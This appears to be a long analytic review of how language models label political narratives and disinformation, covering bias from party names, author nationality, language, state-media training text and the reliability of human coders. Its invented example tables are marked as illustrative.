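The benchmark does not test outsider movements directly. Its credible texts are rebuttals of disinformation, so an emotional credible text usually defended the mainstream position. Nobody tested true but angry complaints against a government. Narrative mapping is also a different task, identifying which claim a text makes. Style should matter less there, except for labels such as "Amplifying Climate Fears", which require the coder to judge whether the alarm is excessive. Sosnowski and colleagues suggest extracting the bare claim from a text before classifying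 it. The method that Upravitelev and colleagues examined already includes a similar extraction step.

Translation may put outsider parties at a further disadvantage. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research by Lerner and Yvon, which found that models translated European Parliament speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left, the far right and the Greens. If an agency translates texts into English before labelling them, it may lose more of what the outsider parties said.

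### Old models, few retests

Most of these results come from older models. The party-cue study used models from 2023 and 2024, and the name-swap study, *EU DisinfoTest* and the BBC and *Guardian* comparison used models of roughly the same generation. *Two Wrongs, No Right* appeared in 2026 but tested only small models. Banik and colleagues tested GPT-5, the newest model in the group. There appears to be no published party-swap test on a model released in 2026.

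Even recent work often relies on older models. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, November 2026) used GPT-4o to help score 408,464 American television news episodes. The findings held when the researchers repeated the main analysis on a random subset with four other models of differing political leanings. This supports their conclusions, but it is not a swap test and does not show how current models handle party names.

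The older results give conflicting hints about what a retest would find. In *EU DisinfoTest*, the stronger models were usually harder to mislead with emotional language, so style may cause fewer errors in newer models. In the name-swap study, the larger models were more biased, possibly because they knew more about each politician, and newer models know more still. An agency can find out cheaply by repeating the Austrian test, which takes 1,000 short requests.

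### Bias or a real difference?

A model could pass all of these tests and still label one party's posts twice as often as the other's. That party may publish more of what the label describes, in which case any fair system would flag it more often.

The best evidence for such a difference comes from X's Community Notes, where users rather than professional fact-checkers judge notes that describe a post as misleading. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 218,382 proposed notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. The study inferred the likely party of each post's author mainly from the accounts that person followed.

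Of the notes users proposed, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Partisan users may target their opponents, so the notes that passed the cross-party test are more informative. Of these 19,569 notes, 69.8% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats' posts. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 depending on how the researchers identified party. Republicans' share of the flagged posts was largest for health (81.9%) and smallest for the economy (63.7%).

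Renault and colleagues considered two other explanations for why Republicans' posts collect more notes. The first is that most X users are Republicans. But in a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats wrote more of the posts than Republicans did, even after Elon Musk's takeover brought in more Republicans. The second is that most note writers are Democrats. The cross-party rule should then have made the gap between the parties smaller among accepted notes than among proposed ones. It was larger, because 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts were accepted, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

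Other evidence points the same way. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy websites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. These figures depend on people's ratings of the websites, so a sceptic can again suspect the raters of bias. The study also found that the other countries it covered differed from the United States, so a European agency should not assume the same ratio. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?*, an analysis of German-language notes, warns that frequent checks on right-wing actors are not necessarily evidence of bias.

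Community Notes is an imperfect measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the cross-party rule lets too many polarising posts through. On the most divisive subjects, the two camps may never agree on a note, however misleading the post is. The published notes therefore reflect where the camps agree, and the true ratio could be higher or lower than 2.3.

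The notes also concern whether a post is misleading, whereas a narrative map records which narratives appear, and a narrative can be true. If a codebook includes "Criticism of climate policies", an opposition party that campaigns against those policies will get the label more often, which shows neither bias nor misconduct. The problem arises when an official treats the label as a sign of misinformation and cites a figure like 2.3 to explain the imbalance.

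Counting labels cannot settle whether a gap is real. Suppose a ministry collects 1,000 posts from each side, and the model finds 80% of the posts that carry a given narrative. These are two invented cases:

| Case | Side | Posts with the narrative | Found | False positives | Total labels | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | Pro-government | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 5% |
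| Real difference | Opposition | 200 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 5% |
| Biased model | Pro-government | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80 | 5% |
| Biased model | Opposition | 40 | 32 | 168 | 200 | 17.5% |

The minister's chart shows 80 and 200 in both cases. In the first, the opposition actually uses the narrative five times as often. In the second, both sides use it equally, and the model mislabels the opposition.

To tell the cases apart, people have to read a random sample of posts from each side, including posts the model left unlabelled, and compare the error rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 5% and 17.5% at the usual significance level, they need about 100 posts from each side that don't contain the narrative. For a gap between 5% and 7%, they need about 2,200 from each side. A spot check of 50 articles, common in this field, would miss a modest skew.

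The people who read the sample can be biased too, as the Austrian coders were when they saw the FPÖ's name. An evaluator should hide party names and recruit coders from different political camps. Keeping only the labels the camps agree on would make the reference labels harder to dismiss, but would also discard the most disputed posts, a weakness Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also see in Community Notes.

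Comparing scores over time can also help, because a constant slant in the model would affect every period equally. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4o to score programmes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Over 90% of Fox News episodes came out as conservative, but only about 55% of MSNBC's came out as liberal. If GPT-4o places the centre too far left, Fox will look too extreme and MSNBC too moderate. But from the years before the 2016 election to the years after it, MSNBC's average fell from 46.1 to 34.3 and Fox's rose from 68.6 to 74.9. These changes are better evidence of a real shift than the scores themselves.

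A model with equal false-positive rates, meaning it is equally likely to mislabel an innocent post from either side, can still look unfair. In the "real difference" case, 48 of the 80 labels on pro-government posts are wrong (60%), compared with 40 of the 200 on opposition posts (20%). A pro-government editor could correctly complain that most labels on their side are mistakes, and an opposition editor could correctly complain that their side gets most of the labels.

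## Do labels change with country, language and source?

The Austrian test showed that a party's name can change how a model reads a vague sentence. Governments that map foreign propaganda also need to know whether nationality and language might change an article's label, for example because its author is Chinese or because it is in Russian instead of English. None of the main studies of this involved sorting news by a codebook of narratives. Some tested how models judge a given text, which is close to labelling. Others compared models' answers to political questions, which is further from it.

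### One text, several authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner from China, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral. The models wrote 4,800 short statements, 50 per model on each of 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, renewable energy, Taiwan's sovereignty and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The prompt asked for "the right position to hold".

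The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition the prompt named no author. In the others it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name. That made 192,000 ratings. The bias for a condition c is the average rating under that condition minus the average rating with no author:

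Bias_c = x̄_c − x̄_blind

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a model that rated statements with a model that wrote them. Naming a language model as the author usually changed little. Attributing statements to an unspecified model lowered Mistral's ratings by 0.85 percentage points and raised o3-mini's by 0.6. On the origin of Covid-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% with statements attributed to itself and between 94.5% and 94.8% with those attributed to the other models.

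Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" made a much larger difference, lowering all four models' agreement scores. DeepSeek's average score fell by 6.18 points across all topics. The table shows the change for the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza).

| Model | Change when the author is "a person from China" |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
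| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

On the war in Ukraine alone, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points. On Gaza, it rose by 1.17 points for a Chinese author and fell by 1.47 for an American one. Mistral's ratings moved in the same directions. Agreement also fell for American authors on health care, most of all with Grok 2. Germani and Spitale chart the results for French authors but don't give numbers. Across the whole collection, French and American authors scored higher than Chinese ones.

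The models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek gave a strongly pro-Ukrainian statement 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 15% when it was attributed to a Chinese person, because the statement departed from China's official neutrality. Grok 2 gave a statement supporting universal public health care 95%, but 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the statement did not fit the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the scores reflect an assumption that people share their government's position, rather than hostility to Chinese people as such. The small rise on Gaza fits this reading, since China has long supported a Palestinian state.

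The experiment leaves part of this open because the models wrote the statements as positions they considered right, and the collection probably contains few that a Chinese official would sign. A model that penalises a mismatch between an author's nationality and views might give a higher score to a Chinese author who repeats Beijing's line. Also, the scores measure agreement rather than labelling, and a model can disagree with a text while correctly naming its claim. In narrative mapping, though, a model that expects a Russian columnist to repeat the Kremlin's arguments could find them in a column that only hints at them, and could overlook a Russian who argues the opposite.

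### Swapping the countries in a conflict

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes, aggression and other breaches of international law, and swapped the countries in each. In one version Russia attacks Ukraine, and in the other Ukraine attacks Russia, with the same invented towns and year. Seven open models from the United States, Europe and China classified the act under international law, rated its severity and wrote a defence of each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 5,600 pairs of responses from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the countries.

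Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the raw scores mean little on their own. When the team only reworded the opening line of the prompt, the score for countries in conflict or dispute was 2.54. Swapping the countries raised it to 3.78. For invented countries and peaceful neighbours such as Sweden and Norway, the corresponding figures were 2.25 and 2.82. About two-thirds of the score for contested countries was therefore ordinary inconsistency, but the extra unevenness for those countries appeared in all seven models. The models were least even on China and Taiwan (an average of 5.33), followed closely by Russia and Ukraine (5.24), whose war is the one European governments most want to map. Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest average (2.89).

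The differences appeared mainly in loaded wording and in who got the blame. The smaller of two Qwen models from China's Alibaba dismissed the scenario as false for one country but not the other in 22.3% of the contested pairs. Models from other companies did this in at most 2.8% of pairs. A labelling system built on that Qwen model might leave more articles unlabelled on one side of a war than the other.

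The severity rating is the task most like labelling, because the model returns only a number. Swapping contested countries changed that number by 0.37 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.22 for uncontested ones. The gap is small, but most ratings were at or near 10, which left little room for a larger one. The scenarios were hypothetical and in English only.

### The language of the question

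*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines how a government can influence models that it neither owns nor regulates. It uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news that a government scripts or selects. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends out scripts, which newspapers print as their own articles. The team had 530,694 such articles, plus 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Other websites copy the wording, and the programs that collect web pages for AI training pick up the copies.

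The argument rests on six linked studies:

| Study | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages from state-coordinated news | 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, rising to 24% for documents that mention some leaders and institutions |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from that news | Models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them from memory |
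| 3 | Trained Llama 2 on additional Chinese documents | After 6,400 scripted articles, its Chinese answers favoured the government more than the original model's almost 80% of the time |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English | Nine people judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of pairs |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with questions that real users had asked | The Chinese answers were again more favourable |
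| 6 | Asked about politics in 37 countries, in the local language and in English | The less free the press, the more the local-language answers favoured those in power |

Only 12% of the matching documents in study 1 came from a known government or news site. A company that blocked official sites would still collect most of these documents. State outlets also tend to be free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly put their articles behind paywalls.

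Study 3 comes closest to showing cause and effect. Because Chinese-language text in general might be more favourable to China than English text, the team trained copies of the model on three sets: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, and ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the answers more favourable to China, scripted news most of all. The model trained on web pages still labelled China an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news labelled it a democracy. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, the researchers acknowledge that recently added documents influence models more. The experiment may therefore show a larger effect than the same text would have in a normal training run.

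Study 6 shows only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that no single study is conclusive. Most of the commercial models they tested had been retired by publication. The team reran the analyses on newer models, including GPT-5.5, and the results held. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, lists nine newer models in the comparison of Chinese and English, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

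Russia is not among the 37 countries, because study 6 covers only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. The nearest evidence on Russian comes from Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, which asks current models the same question in several languages. In September 2026 it asked why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three test rounds, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus correctly said in Russian that the annulment had happened, but denied it in English and Romanian. With different wording, Qwen confirmed the annulment in English every time.

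In another test, when asked whether Marine Le Pen's party is pro-Russian, Grok 4.6 began its answer with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French in all five rounds. The answers in both languages described the party's ties to Russia, but "pro-Russian" meant something like acting for the Kremlin in the French answers and included a history of friendly positions in the Ukrainian ones. Two coders without a written definition could easily disagree in the same way.

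Policy Genome also saved the web pages that a search tool returned while the models were answering. These included Russian state or state-linked media for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones. In one case, Mistral's Russian answer about Armenia's election followed an article from a site under EU sanctions. On two questions about American elections, however, none of the seven models' answers clearly differed between languages.

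### Home country or training text?

Language models do not always favour the country that built them. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate leaders and countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They surveyed each model between 1,200 and 10,000 times within three days in March 2025. Mistral did not rate France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than the other models did, and the American models rated Donald Trump negatively. DeepSeek gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan, and consistently rated Macron above Xi Jinping.

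DeepSeek rated Xi and Vladimir Putin significantly higher than the Western models did, and it rated Xi higher still in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. GPT-4o's ratings changed with language in a very similar way, though it rated Xi much lower overall. A model's home country had some effect on its ratings, but models from different countries had a good deal in common, probably because they learned from overlapping text.

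Chang and colleagues then tested whether such ratings affect which claims a model agrees with. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek to hold a given opinion of a leader and asked how much the models agreed with false statements about that leader. The more favourable the opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as that Putin rides bears. The opinion had much less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with hostile falsehoods. In narrative mapping, this matters most for labels such as "Overpraising the West", because a model that agrees with the praise may not label it excessive.

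### From answers to labels

Waight and colleagues, Policy Genome and the home-country audit all measured models' answers rather than the labels they assign, so the objection to political questionnaires applies to these studies too. A model could wrongly deny that Romania annulled an election and still correctly label an article that says "Romania's judges stole the election".

Evidence about models' answers is relevant to their labels only if assigning the label requires knowledge or judgement that the article does not supply. "Downplaying climate change" is one such label. Labelling false claims about Romania's election would likewise require knowing whether the court annulled it.

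The language of the article must also have the same effect as the language of the question. In the answering studies, the whole question was in Chinese, Russian or French. An agency with an English codebook would typically give the model English instructions followed by a Russian article, and the English instructions might be enough to make the model judge as it does in English. None of these studies tested that combination. In the small multilingual test by Fraile-Hernández and colleagues, Calme's F1 score gave no sign of a problem with Russian news, but F1 doesn't measure whether mistakes favour one side.

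Finally, the effect must differ between the groups that the map compares. If a model misses a fifth of pro-Kremlin narratives in every language, the map understates each language's count by the same proportion, so the comparison between languages is still fair.

### One war in two languages

Suppose a ministry wants to compare how its country's English-language and Russian-language press covers the war in Ukraine. It collects 1,000 articles in each language and has a language model label them all with one English codebook. In both sets, 200 articles carry the narrative "Discrediting the West, Diplomacy". In English, the model finds 160 of these and wrongly applies the label to 40 others, so the chart shows 200.

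Translating the Russian articles into English before labelling them can add false labels. Russian has small words that mark a claim as somebody else's. "Zapad, mol, ustal ot Ukrainy" means roughly "The West, they say, is tired of Ukraine", often with a hint of doubt. If the translation drops "mol", a columnist who was mocking the claim appears to be making it. Translation can also remove a misleading signal. "Na Ukraine" and "v Ukraine" both translate as "in Ukraine", but the choice between them can be political, since Kyiv prefers "v". Many people say "na" out of habit, and a model reading the original could take it as a sign of pro-Kremlin views.

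Source cues can also add false labels. If the prompt includes the outlet's name or a Moscow byline, the model may label ambiguous articles according to the views it associates with Russians, as DeepSeek did with Chinese authors. Removing the byline only partly solves this, because the language also suggests where the writer comes from. That can mislead the model, since a Russian-language article may come from Riga or Kharkiv.

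The training data could have the opposite effect. If it contains "special military operation" thousands of times in Russian, a model may treat the phrase as the ordinary name of the war rather than as part of an argument. It would then miss some articles that a human coder would label. This is conjecture, because Waight and colleagues traced state-coordinated text only in Chinese. The sizes of the three effects in the table are invented but plausible.

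| Russian-language articles | Correct labels | False labels | Total on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model works as well as in English | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Translation drops words like "mol" | 160 | 64 | 224 |
| Bylines settle doubtful cases | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Model overlooks familiar state phrasing | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| All three effects | 120 | 104 | 224 |

With all three effects, 46% of the Russian labels are wrong, compared with 20% of the English ones, and the model misses 80 of the 200 Russian articles that do carry the narrative. The difference in the chart still looks small and believable, at 224 Russian articles and 200 English ones.

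The ministry can measure the effects of language and of the source's name separately. It could have professional translators put 200 articles into the other language, then label both versions with and without the source's name, which takes 800 requests per model. A label that changes only when the language changes suggests a language effect, and the same comparison works for the source's name. The influence of training data is harder to isolate, because outsiders can't retrain a commercial model with particular texts removed.

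### Hiding the source

The easiest remedy is to hide the author and outlet from the model, as Haider and colleagues do with the publisher's name, but this can't remove a model's own leaning on the subject. In the source-framing experiment, models agreed closely with one another on most topics when they saw no author. Taiwan was an exception. Even with no author named, DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements on the island's sovereignty was only 56%, compared with 92% for its own statements.

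*Poli-Bias* gives some evidence that a strong model may not need country names hidden. Abboud and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 score some of the pairs again without the names. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, the scores with names hidden and visible agreed at 0.97, compared with 0.99 for two runs with the names visible. Claude was judging other models' answers rather than news, but both tasks require judging a text the model has been given.

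If an agency hides the names of the countries in an article, a model can't tell "Discrediting Ukraine" from criticism of Russia. The sensible compromise is to remove the byline, the outlet and phrases such as "our Moscow correspondent", but keep the names of the countries the article is about.

### Using models from several countries

The results so far offer little support for combining an American, a European and a Chinese model to balance national biases. All four models lowered their ratings for Chinese authors, so a majority vote couldn't have corrected that bias. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, lowered them the most, so adding it to a panel would have made the bias worse.

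A model's country of origin can also affect how it labels articles. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model might therefore return no label for the articles that a ministry most wants to compare. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) found that regional differences between models largely match differences between the regions' main languages. A panel of models from different countries may therefore be less diverse than it appears if it receives all its instructions in English.

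Using several models still helps to find doubtful cases. Abboud and colleagues had a second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, score every pair that Claude had scored. GLM's scores for contested countries were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher, depending on the model being tested, but the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically and reached the same conclusion on 19 of 21 comparisons. This suggests that two models used by a ministry may agree on which newspaper carries a narrative more often but disagree on how often either does. A person should review the articles on which the models disagree.

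### Native-speaker coders

A native Russian speaker would notice "mol" and would know that "na Ukraine" may not signal a political position. No automatic method judges such wording as reliably, so the ministry's reference labels for Russian should come from people who read the original articles. If a second group labels the same articles in translation, the difference between the two sets of labels shows how much translation affects the labeling.

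Native speakers can be biased too, as the Austrian coders were. A Russian speaker who grew up in Kharkiv and one who grew up in Moscow may read the same column about the war differently, so the ministry needs both.

Using a separate team of coders for each language can also distort comparisons between languages. Nikolaidis and colleagues had to do this for *PolyNarrative*, which is reasonable for testing models within each language. In a map that compares languages, though, a stricter Russian team would make the Russian press look more moderate than the English press. The ministry can estimate how much of the gap comes from the teams by having bilingual coders label a shared set of articles from both languages. Such coders are hard to find for less widely used languages, where a ministry is also least able to check the model in other ways.

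## What agreement with human coders does and does not show

When researchers score a model against human coders, they treat the coders' labels as the right answers. That is reasonable if the coders understand the codebook the same way, if their politics do not affect their labels, and if they decide before they see the model's choice. Recent studies cast some doubt on all three conditions.

Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, looked at how academics check their models. Among 2,143 articles from leading social science journals, they found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. In 39 tasks the researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measurement of the same thing, and in 30 of them that measurement came from people. The articles reported no check for eight tasks. Some checks were limited. One article compared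 the model with human labels on 50 of 68,000 posts, and for six tasks the researchers did not say how well their coders agreed.

In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Trained coders may share an understanding of such a word from their studies and meetings. A model takes a meaning from its training data, and nobody can trace that meaning to its source. Desai and colleagues consider leaving a concept undefined riskiest when its meaning varies between cultures, as with "political extremism", and this surely applies to "disinformation narrative" too.

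### Coders and their politics

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) measures how much people disagree about labels of this kind. The study collected 97,696 posts from X that contained the words "election" and "2024". Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta labelled each post as conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire, and could apply several labels or none. Then 34 American crowd workers labelled 1,000 of the posts using the same definitions, with three workers on each post. The table gives the average agreement (Cohen's kappa) between two workers and between two models.

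| Category | Two crowd workers | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 |

The models were far more consistent than the people, but this is only weak evidence that they were right, because models can share a mistake. They also differed a good deal in how often they used the same label. With the same prompt, one model found speculation in 32.8% of posts and another in 58.6%.

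The team then compared the majority vote of three models with the majority vote of the three workers. Kappa was 0.62 for conspiracy, 0.43 for hate speech, 0.31 for speculation and 0.23 for satire. All four figures are higher than the agreement between two individual workers, but that comparison favours the models because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. In the finished dataset, 59.6% of the posts carry at least one label for "harmful" content, which includes satire. An official who saw only that percentage would not know that people could barely agree on what counted as speculation.

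The workers also reported their politics, which had a small effect on their labels. The team measured the link between the two with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no link and 1 when one thing completely determines the other. The strongest link was between ideology and speculation, at 0.27. It was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy. Workers further to the right labelled somewhat more posts as hate speech and slightly fewer as speculation.

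Even this modest result is uncertain. The 34 workers included 14 Democrats, 16 independents and only three Republicans, so what looks like a Republican pattern could reflect the habits of three individuals. The statistical tests also treated about 3,000 judgements as independent, which makes the links look more certain than they are.

The mix of workers matters more for the reference labels. If every worker was equally likely to get any post, about three-quarters of the posts had no Republican among their three coders, and Republicans formed a majority on fewer than 2%. A model that reads posts as Democrats and independents do would therefore score higher against these labels than one that reads them as Republicans do.

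### Texts that divide people

A supporter of the models can reply that the models make mistakes mainly where people do. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three models label online comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. They used three versions of each prompt and collected 75,223 labels, then checked which human coders the models tended to agree with.

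The coders' gender, race and education made little difference to how often the models agreed with them. The probability that a model agreed with any group was always between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the data: the models agreed more with white coders about offensiveness, but more with non-white coders in one of the two toxicity collections. Disagreement among people about the same text was by far the best predictor of disagreement between a model and a coder.

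Brown and colleagues point out that some disagreement with human coders is unavoidable. If five coders split three to two, any answer contradicts at least two of them. Their data did not include the coders' politics, and all the texts were in English.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the comparison on political material, using the codebooks of 14 political science papers. The coders were 13 models, three doctoral students trained in political science, and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that people disagreed about, and a clearer codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. The paper concludes that a model is not necessarily wrong when its label for a borderline text differs from the human one. The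 study is the best evidence so far that recent models can stand in for human coders on political texts.

But a government's map also depends on how the model labels borderline texts. Suppose 100 newspaper columns are so ambiguous that two coders each find the narrative in a random half of them. The coders will agree with each other on about 50 columns. A model that finds the narrative in all 100 will also agree with each coder on about 50. Kappa is about zero for every pair, so on both measures the model agrees with the coders as well as they agree with each other. But the model adds 100 columns to the map, while each coder would add about 50. If the codebook mostly lists arguments against the government's policies, ambiguous columns will probably be more common in opposition papers, and those papers will get most of the extra labels.

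### Similar scores, more labels

Upravitelev and colleagues tested whether models could judge newly discovered narratives. Software had proposed 1,041 narratives from two collections, the climate advertisements and the *PolyNarrative* news articles, using both the clustering and the network method. Two team members decided whether each narrative could plausibly function as disinformation. If so, they also decided whether it matched one of four existing labels, covered the same topics without matching a label, or fell outside those topics. The team then gave the task to two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Each model answered in four roles: investigative journalist, political scientist, conspiracy researcher and fact-checker.

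On whether a narrative was disinformation, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 between the human majority and each model's majority, and from 0.50 to 0.58 between the two human coders. The two ranges cover different cases, so they don't show that the models are at least as reliable as a human coder. Two people form a majority only when they agree, so the first range leaves out the narratives on which they disagreed, about a quarter of the total. Even on the remaining, easier cases, the models' kappa with the human coders reached only about 0.6.

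The share of proposed narratives that each judge called disinformation shows what the averages hide.

| Collection and method | Person A | Person B | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate advertisements, clustering | 66% | 58% | 71% | 61% |
| Climate advertisements, network | 58% | 52% | 63% | 54% |
| News articles, clustering | 66% | 53% | 79% | 75% |
| News articles, network | 54% | 40% | 68% | 64% |

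Gemma labeled more narratives as disinformation than either person did on all four lists, and Qwen did so on both news lists. Of the 392 narratives on the last list, person B labeled 158 as disinformation, person A 213, and Gemma about 266. A ministry that replaced its two analysts with Gemma would get a much longer list of disinformation narratives, and the kappa scores would not show this. Comparing Gemma with a second model would not have revealed the problem either, because Gemma and Qwen agreed with each other (0.76 to 0.83) much more than either agreed with the people.

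The models were also poor at recognising that a narrative was new. Across the four lists, at least one person placed 92 narratives outside the collections' topics, and at least one of the eight model judges did the same for only 21 of those. For narratives that fitted the topics but matched none of the labels offered, the models recognised 107 of 249. They often used an existing label instead. Qwen matched more than half of the proposed news narratives to an existing label, while the two people matched between a fifth and a third. A government system that did this would put a new domestic complaint under the nearest hostile narrative already on its list.

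The human answers are also unreliable. The two people agreed on only 24 of the 92 narratives outside the topics. Both also accepted as disinformation a narrative that began "National security depends on total self-reliance in energy and military production", a view many mainstream politicians hold. The guidelines asked whether a claim "could plausibly function" as disinformation, and almost any political claim could. So the models may have over-recognised disinformation even compared with two people who already applied the label broadly. Upravitelev and colleagues conclude that these models cannot yet replace human judges, though unanimous model verdicts might serve as a first filter.

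A one-sided error can also exaggerate a real pattern. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared experts' labels for the ideology of news articles with labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and estimated how much an article's tone towards a topic affected the label. On partisan topics, the effect in the models' labels had the same direction as in the experts' labels, but it was regularly larger when the models had no training examples. Training GPT-4o-mini on labelled examples often brought the effect closer to the size found in the experts' labels.

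### The NATO centre's evaluation

One of the published evaluations closest to official use comes from NATO StratCom COE, the research centre in Riga. In *AI in Support of StratCom*, Barbu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemini Pro and two Mistral models on 19 English and four Latvian news articles, mainly about the damage to the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. One task was called "narrative detection", but it meant listing the people, places and events in an article, working out how they were related, and arranging them into a plot with a climax and a resolution. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a columnist was arguing that the West is tired of Ukraine.

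The evaluation does show specific weaknesses in how the models identified actors. In English, they found the main actors but cluttered their lists with ones that had little to do with the pipeline, such as the Mediterranean. The models also tended to label Russia and Finland as locations when the article described them as political actors. In Latvian, several models made the same mistake with NATO and the EU. The centre published its code, articles and prompts, so anyone can check these findings.

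The models also did worse in Latvian than in English at choosing an article's topics. A human expert assigned 96 topics to 14 of the English articles, and Llama chose 78 of these and 16 others. The expert assigned 22 topics to the four Latvian articles, and Llama chose eight of these and 12 others. Mistral Large did best in Latvian, choosing 15 of the 22, but it also chose 18 others. The gap between the two languages is large enough that it is probably real, but with only four Latvian articles, the ranking of the models could change if the expert had read one article differently.

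In the narrative task, people did not rate the importance of each person or place themselves but checked the model's ratings against the article. This weakens the human comparison because, as the report concedes, seeing the model's ratings could have biased them. The early checks on the Media Bias Detector had the same weakness.

The researchers decided that a fixed set of correct answers was not feasible for sentiment analysis, so they read each model's output and marked it correct if the explanation and the judgement made sense together. Two people reviewed the English outputs and one reviewed the Latvian. Gemini Pro scored 72% in English and 88% in Latvian, and GPT-4 scored 86% and 94%. It would be surprising if the models understood Latvian better, given their other results. The four Latvian articles may have been easier, or the Latvian reviewer more lenient, but the study's design does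 not let us distinguish between these explanations.

The sentiment scores also do not account for whatever a model left out. In Latvian, 80 of GPT-4's 85 judgements passed, compared with 223 of Mistral Large's 314. GPT-4 had a higher pass rate, but Mistral Large produced almost three times as many valid judgements.

For political bias, the choice of articles matters most. The team left out tabloids and highly partisan outlets to reduce bias, and did not consider the political leanings of the remaining outlets. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can follow a news story, but it removes the texts in which a partisan skew would be easiest to see. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence about whether a model treats an opposition columnist differently from a pro-government one. It supports the narrower conclusion that these five models needed human supervision in Latvian, though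 newer models may need less. The centre recommends human oversight in both languages.

### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

Human oversight works less well if the model's answer sways the people checking it. The Delaware researchers who collected the election posts tested whether this happens in a separate experiment, reported in *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026). They asked 124 American crowd workers to label news snippets as left, centre or right. Each worker read three snippets about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, without seeing the outlets' names. The workers chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation, which was one sentence long for half of them and three points long for the others, and chose again.

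| 372 judgements | Before seeing the model's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between readers (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the model | 61% | 72% |
| Agreement with the outlet's known leaning | 47% | 47% |
| Average confidence | 5.29 | 5.75 |

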